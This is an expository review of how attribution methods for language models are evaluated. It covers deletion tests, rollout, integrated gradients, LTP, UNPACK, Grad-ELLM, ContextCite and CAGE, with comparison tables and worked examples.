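Most comparisons of attribution methods use deletion tests. The comparison by Jantsch and colleagues includes integrated gradients, rollout and several newer methods. It measures recovery, the average probability of the correct token when only the top-scored embeddings are kept, and disruption, the average when those embeddings are zeroed. The total score is recovery minus disruption, and higher scores are better.

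Suppose a context has three tokens. Removing the top one, two and three tokens leaves 20, 10 and 0 per cent of the original probability, an average of 10. Keeping only the top one, two and three leaves 60, 90 and 100 per cent, an average of 83. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a total score of 73.

The first dataset, Known 1000, consists of short factual statements that the model completes correctly. The second, SQuAD, has questions about a paragraph, with answers of one or two words. The third has 1,000 short film reviews from IMDb. On SQuAD and IMDb, Jantsch and colleagues deleted tokens only from the paragraph or review and left the rest of the prompt intact. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

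| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Mean attention from the last position | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

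Rollout did worse than a random order on Known 1000, and did so with all five other models Jantsch and colleagues tried. This may be because it drifts towards early tokens. On SQuAD it easily beat the random order but scored less than half as much as mean attention, so multiplying the attention matrices was less informative than averaging them.

Mean attention also beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, although the two were nearly tied on IMDb. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, integrated gradients won only with Mistral 7B on Known 1000 (28.42 against 23.66). Mean attention's success is surprising, since it uses neither the value vectors nor the predicted token. But it suits SQuAD, because the answer is usually a phrase from the paragraph, and heads that copy a phrase attend to it.

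Integrated gradients beat input times gradient in all twelve combinations. This conflicts with the tests by Liu and colleagues, in which the extra steps in integrated gradients rarely helped. The two groups used different texts and summarised the curves differently, so whether the extra steps help seems to depend on the test.

LTP had the highest total in ten of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were Known 1000 with Qwen3, where DePass scored 20.50 to LTP's 15.83, and IMDb with Llama 2, where mean attention scored 31.85 to LTP's 26.32. On the first two datasets in the table, LTP led because of its recovery score. Its disruption score on SQuAD was 17.73, slightly worse than mean attention's 17.06.

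Small differences between these totals mean little, because each total comes from a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, Jantsch and colleagues report an IMDb total of 38.26 for LTP with the same settings, and they do not explain why it differs from 30.17.

For heads and neurons, attribution patching, a one-step method related to integrated gradients, was often the closest competitor to LTP. On Known 1000, it scored 81.39 with Llama 3.1, compared with 123.50 for LTP, but with GPT-2 Large it scored higher than LTP, 230.65 to 191.11. Total scores can exceed 100 because a model that keeps only the components supporting an answer may give that answer a higher probability than the full model does.

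### A ranking and its reverse

A total well below the random score is informative, because the reversed ranking scores equally far above it. If we reverse the ranking in the three-token example, removing tokens leaves 90, 60 and 0 per cent, and keeping them leaves 10, 20 and 100. The total falls from 73 to −7, and the average of the two totals is 33. Any ranking of these tokens and its reverse also average 33, because removing the top tokens leaves the same text as keeping the bottom ones. A random order therefore scores 33 on average.

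With $n$ tokens, this average is the difference between the probabilities for the full and the empty context, divided by $n$. It is close to zero for long texts, which would explain why the random order scored 8.56 on the short factual statements and less than 2 on the others.

A reversed ranking should thus score twice the random score minus the original score. For Information Flow Routes on Known 1000, this gives 2 × 8.56 − (−4.27) = 21.39, higher than every method in the table except LTP. Reversing rollout's ranking would give 14.66, about the same as integrated gradients. Reversing DePass's ranking on IMDb would move it from last place to second, with 18.82. In these cases, the methods found the tokens that mattered but ranked many of them near the bottom.

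The random scores contain some noise. With Llama 2, the random order scored −1.18 on IMDb, although its expected score should be slightly above zero. Information Flow Routes' score of −0.51 on IMDb with Llama 3.1 is therefore not clearly worse than chance, unlike its score on Known 1000.

### Two opposite results for Information Flow Routes

Chen and colleagues found that Information Flow Routes did almost as well as their own method, UNPACK, on GPT-2 small with 300 sentences from the Pile, a large text collection.

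| Method | Score | Sentences with a score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

Chen and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or rollout, even in the appendices, so their results don't show how UNPACK compares with these two older methods. The scoring formula does not explain the disagreement about Information Flow Routes, because Chen and colleagues also zeroed embeddings and also scored methods by recovery minus disruption, in units of probability.

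The model family is not a sufficient explanation either. With GPT-2 Large on Known 1000, Jantsch and colleagues obtained 0.59 for Information Flow Routes, compared with 7.88 for the random order.

The prompts could explain it. Chen and colleagues chose sentences of 8 to 45 tokens for which the model predicted a content word with a probability of at least 0.1. In ordinary text, the words just before a prediction often determine it, as "United" nearly determines "States". In a factual statement, the answer often depends on a name several tokens back. A method that ranks recent tokens highest would therefore do well on ordinary text but badly on factual statements. Information Flow Routes may have this tendency, since it follows whatever makes up most of the residual stream at the last position, including that position's own embedding. Comparing it with a ranking of tokens by how recent they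 are would help to check this, but neither paper includes one.

The treatment of the first token may also differ. Both groups excluded special tokens from deletion, which removes the effect of an attention sink on the opening marker. But GPT-2's tokenizer adds no such marker by default. If Jantsch and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large without one, the first word probably became the sink, and Information Flow Routes may have ranked it too high. This would not explain the result for Llama 3.1, which normally has an opening marker.

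Finally, Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of Information Flow Routes instead of using the released code, so the two groups may have tested slightly different methods. Running both versions on both sets of prompts would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether Information Flow Routes ranks tokens well.

The 0.001 difference between UNPACK and Information Flow Routes is too small to matter. When Chen and colleagues varied UNPACK's floor on 15 prompts, its score ranged from 0.045 to 0.060 for the settings that worked, with no clear trend.

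The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is larger, which suggests that crediting tokens for their influence on attention weights improves the ranking. A test of LTP supports this. When Jantsch et al. gave all the credit in attention heads to the values and none to the queries and keys, the IMDb total fell from 38.26 to 28.37. However, You et al. found the opposite for short reviews with BERT, where CP-LRP agreed better with the effect of masking single tokens. The benefit may therefore be specific to decoders or to this type of test.

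### What zeroing an embedding does

A zeroed token stays in the context and still receives attention. In a Llama model, which has no biases in its attention layers, a zero embedding gives a key of zero in the first layer, so the attention score for that position is 0. The softmax turns this score into a positive weight. If two tokens have scores of −1 and −2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Zeroing the second token raises its score to 0, and the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The first token then contributes much less to the head's output, even though only the second was zeroed.

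Language models are not normally trained on zero embeddings, so a drop in probability may reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the missing information. Chen and colleagues had a related problem when choosing their sentences. Without their filter, two thirds of the predicted tokens would have been line breaks and punctuation marks, which become more likely as the context degrades. Removing the most important tokens can raise the probability of such predictions, so a deletion test would give a correct ranking a poor score.

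Integrated gradients did worse than mean attention in nearly all of the comparisons by Jantsch and colleagues. Zeroing inputs should instead favour integrated gradients when its baseline is also zero, because the test and the method then use the same reference input. Interactions between tokens, numerical error and the model's behaviour on the path from the zero baseline to the input could all contribute to the poor result.

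Authors also have some freedom to choose tests that favor their own method. LTP ranked first in the LTP paper, UNPACK in the UNPACK paper, and Grad-ELLM on one of the two main measures in the Grad-ELLM paper. None of these papers tests more than one of the three methods. Comparisons between older methods are less exposed to this problem, since the authors had no method of their own to promote.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

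In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and zeroes it otherwise. Repeated many times, the test reflects the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Huang and Chan found that the test is flawed because methods with larger scores keep more of the text. On IMDb, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores, 18 with integrated gradients and 8 with Value Zeroing. Random scores ranked second out of eight methods on how well the retained words preserved the output. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better, and it kept 62 words.

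They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a token has a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps their order but lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

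The two metrics measure how much the model's probabilities change across the whole vocabulary, relative to the change from zeroing all the tokens. In the first, high-scored tokens tend to be kept, and a smaller change gives a better result. In the second, those tokens tend to be removed, and a larger change is better. The next table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over five datasets. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages.

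| Method | Keeping high-scored tokens | Removing them | Removing them, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLift | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.549 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 |
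| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.476 |

ReAGent is Zhao and Shan's method, which replaces words with the predictions of a second model. Rollout is not in the comparison.

The ranking in the third column depends heavily on BoolQ. Scores on that dataset lie between 1.56 and 2.40, while no score on the other datasets exceeds 0.82. A value above 1 means removing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing the whole input. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing moves from eighth place to first and Grad-ELLM from first to fourth. Grad-ELLM also had a tuning advantage, because Huang and Chan chose the best-performing number of layers for it to combine for each dataset and model.

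With Mistral 7B, the averages for removing tokens ranged only from 0.490 to 0.520, and integrated gradients did no better than random scores (both 0.499). With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, integrated gradients did worse than random scores at removing tokens (0.366 against 0.377), while last-layer attention scored 0.416.

Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order. Either way, users who look only at the few darkest words of a heatmap may be misled.

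Huang and Chan also ran the test with attention weights fixed at their values from the original text. Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh place for token removal with Llama, and Value Zeroing came first. This version would be a fairer test of methods that freeze attention by design, such as CP-LRP and DePass, but the comparison included none of them.

Huang and Chan ran ordinary deletion tests on the three classification datasets. Last-layer attention beat integrated gradients on average for both Llama and Mistral, although one of the differences was tiny. Jantsch and colleagues had found much the same for mean attention. This agreement is stronger evidence than either paper's ranking of its own method.

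### Training a model for missing tokens

Even with the amount of text held equal, the model still receives zero embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, argues that the remedy has to come from training. It says that attribution methods explain models that were never trained to make the explanation a valid way to intervene. For instance, a score may reflect local sensitivity without predicting the effect of removing a word.

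Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training inputs already include text with words replaced by masks. In standard training of this type, the share of masked tokens varies from none to all. A deletion test covers the same range as it removes more of the text.

The approach requires a new model, so it can't fix a test on an existing one such as Llama or GPT-2. It also lowers performance somewhat. Guide Labs reports benchmark results within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Training with masks also wouldn't solve the problem of redundant words.

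### Planted shortcuts and random weights

Another way to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs is to train a model so that the tokens that determine its output are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial tokens that determined the label to the training data of text classifiers. In the simplest case, one token always meant "positive" and another "negative". In harder cases, a token counted only together with a second one, or only in a certain order. After checking that the classifier had learned the rule, they measured whether attribution methods ranked the added tokens highest.

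In "Will You Find These Shortcuts?", Bastings et al. tested gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and LSTM classifiers, using training data with planted shortcuts to the label. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did badly even when the shortcut was a single token, and the best method depended on the model and the task. Bastings et al. recommend repeating the test for each new combination of model and task.

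A planted shortcut provides a known correct answer to check an explanation against, without deleting anything, but it is much simpler than the evidence in most texts. The test shows whether a method finds a token that decides the label on its own, but not whether it divides credit correctly among twenty words that each contribute a little, as in a film review.

The prompt about Alice and Bob serves a similar purpose for language models, but its known circuit does not determine how large each token's score should be.

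Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attributions. Attributions that hardly change can't explain what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, failed because its attributions stayed almost the same.

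Rollout would probably show a similar weakness in a deep decoder with random weights. Small random weights make attention nearly uniform, and rollout then favours the first token much as it does in a trained model, so its scores for the two models could look alike.

This check can only rule methods out, because a method could pass by returning numbers that depend arbitrarily on the weights and have nothing to do with which tokens mattered.

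### Removing whole sentences

When users want to know which parts of a long document an answer came from, they can remove sentences instead of zeroing tokens. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sentences from the context and records how likely the model is to give its original answer each time. It then fits a linear model,

$$\hat{f}(m) = b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

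where $m_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\hat{f}$ predicts the log-odds of the answer. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that most answers depend on only a few sentences.

Removing random sets of sentences handles redundancy better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the answer, so the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero. But across random sets, the average output is 1 when a given one of the two is present and 0.5 when it is missing, so a linear fit without the penalty gives each a weight of 0.5.

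ContextCite does not depend on the model's internals, and its shortened texts are closer to natural input than zeroed embeddings are. However, it needs dozens of forward passes for each answer and scores sentences instead of tokens. Ablation time grows quickly at a finer scale. For one IMDb review, Huang and Chan measured 45 seconds for Value Zeroing, 6.5 seconds for integrated gradients and 0.3 seconds for attention weights. Because ContextCite takes more computation, it is more suitable for checking faster methods on a sample than for replacing them. Agreement with ContextCite would show only that a faster method predicts the effect of removing sentences, not that it measures their contribution.

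### Explaining answers that follow generated reasoning

In all the tests so far, the methods explain a prediction from the text before it. If a model writes out several steps of reasoning first, it may have generated most of that text itself. The usual approach scores only the prompt and ignores the credit that goes to generated sentences, so it can miss a fact in the prompt that the model used early in its reasoning and did not refer to again.

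Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, can use the scores of any attribution method. It applies that method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along all routes is

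$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because each generated sentence depends only on earlier text.

Suppose the model first writes a sentence that depends 90 per cent on prompt sentence 1 and 10 per cent on prompt sentence 2. Its answer then depends 80 per cent on the generated sentence and 20 per cent on prompt sentence 2. A method that counts only direct influence assigns nothing to prompt sentence 1. CAGE assigns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to prompt sentence 1 and the remaining 0.28 to prompt sentence 2.

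The calculation resembles rollout, with generated sentences in place of layers. Like rollout, it can't show that a step worked against the answer, and it assumes that each sentence passes on the content of its sources in fixed proportions. It assigns all the credit to the prompt by design, whereas rollout's drift to the first token is unintended.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task used arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. These are the results for that task with the larger Llama model:

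| Method that supplies the scores | Deletion, direct influence only | Deletion, CAGE | Coverage, direct influence only | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Context length probing | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.441 | 0.502 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.472 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.262 | 0.437 |

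The deletion columns give the area under the probability curve as the top-scored sentences are removed, so lower is better. Coverage is the proportion of relevant sentences that get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz apply it, removes sentences and measures the change in the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

CAGE improved the deletion score in all 80 comparisons in the paper's two main tables, which cover arithmetic problems, a fact-listing task and questions that require several steps. The average improvement was 16 per cent on the arithmetic problems and 11 per cent on the other two tasks. Coverage improved in 17 of 20 cases. These consistent gains are good evidence that ignoring generated text loses information, whichever method supplies the scores.

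The coverage results are weaker evidence than the deletion results because they depend on the assumption that the model should rely about equally on every sentence a person would need. Also, a sentence such as "Unrelated sentence." is an easy distractor.

The differences between the underlying methods were often larger than the gain from CAGE. In the table, integrated gradients with CAGE still did much worse on the deletion test than sentence removal without CAGE. The deletion test favours sentence removal because both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens. But Walker and Ewetz also used the embedding of that token as the baseline for integrated gradients, so a mismatched baseline can't explain its poor result. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite, which measures how removing prompt sentences affects a whole response, without tracing credit through each step.
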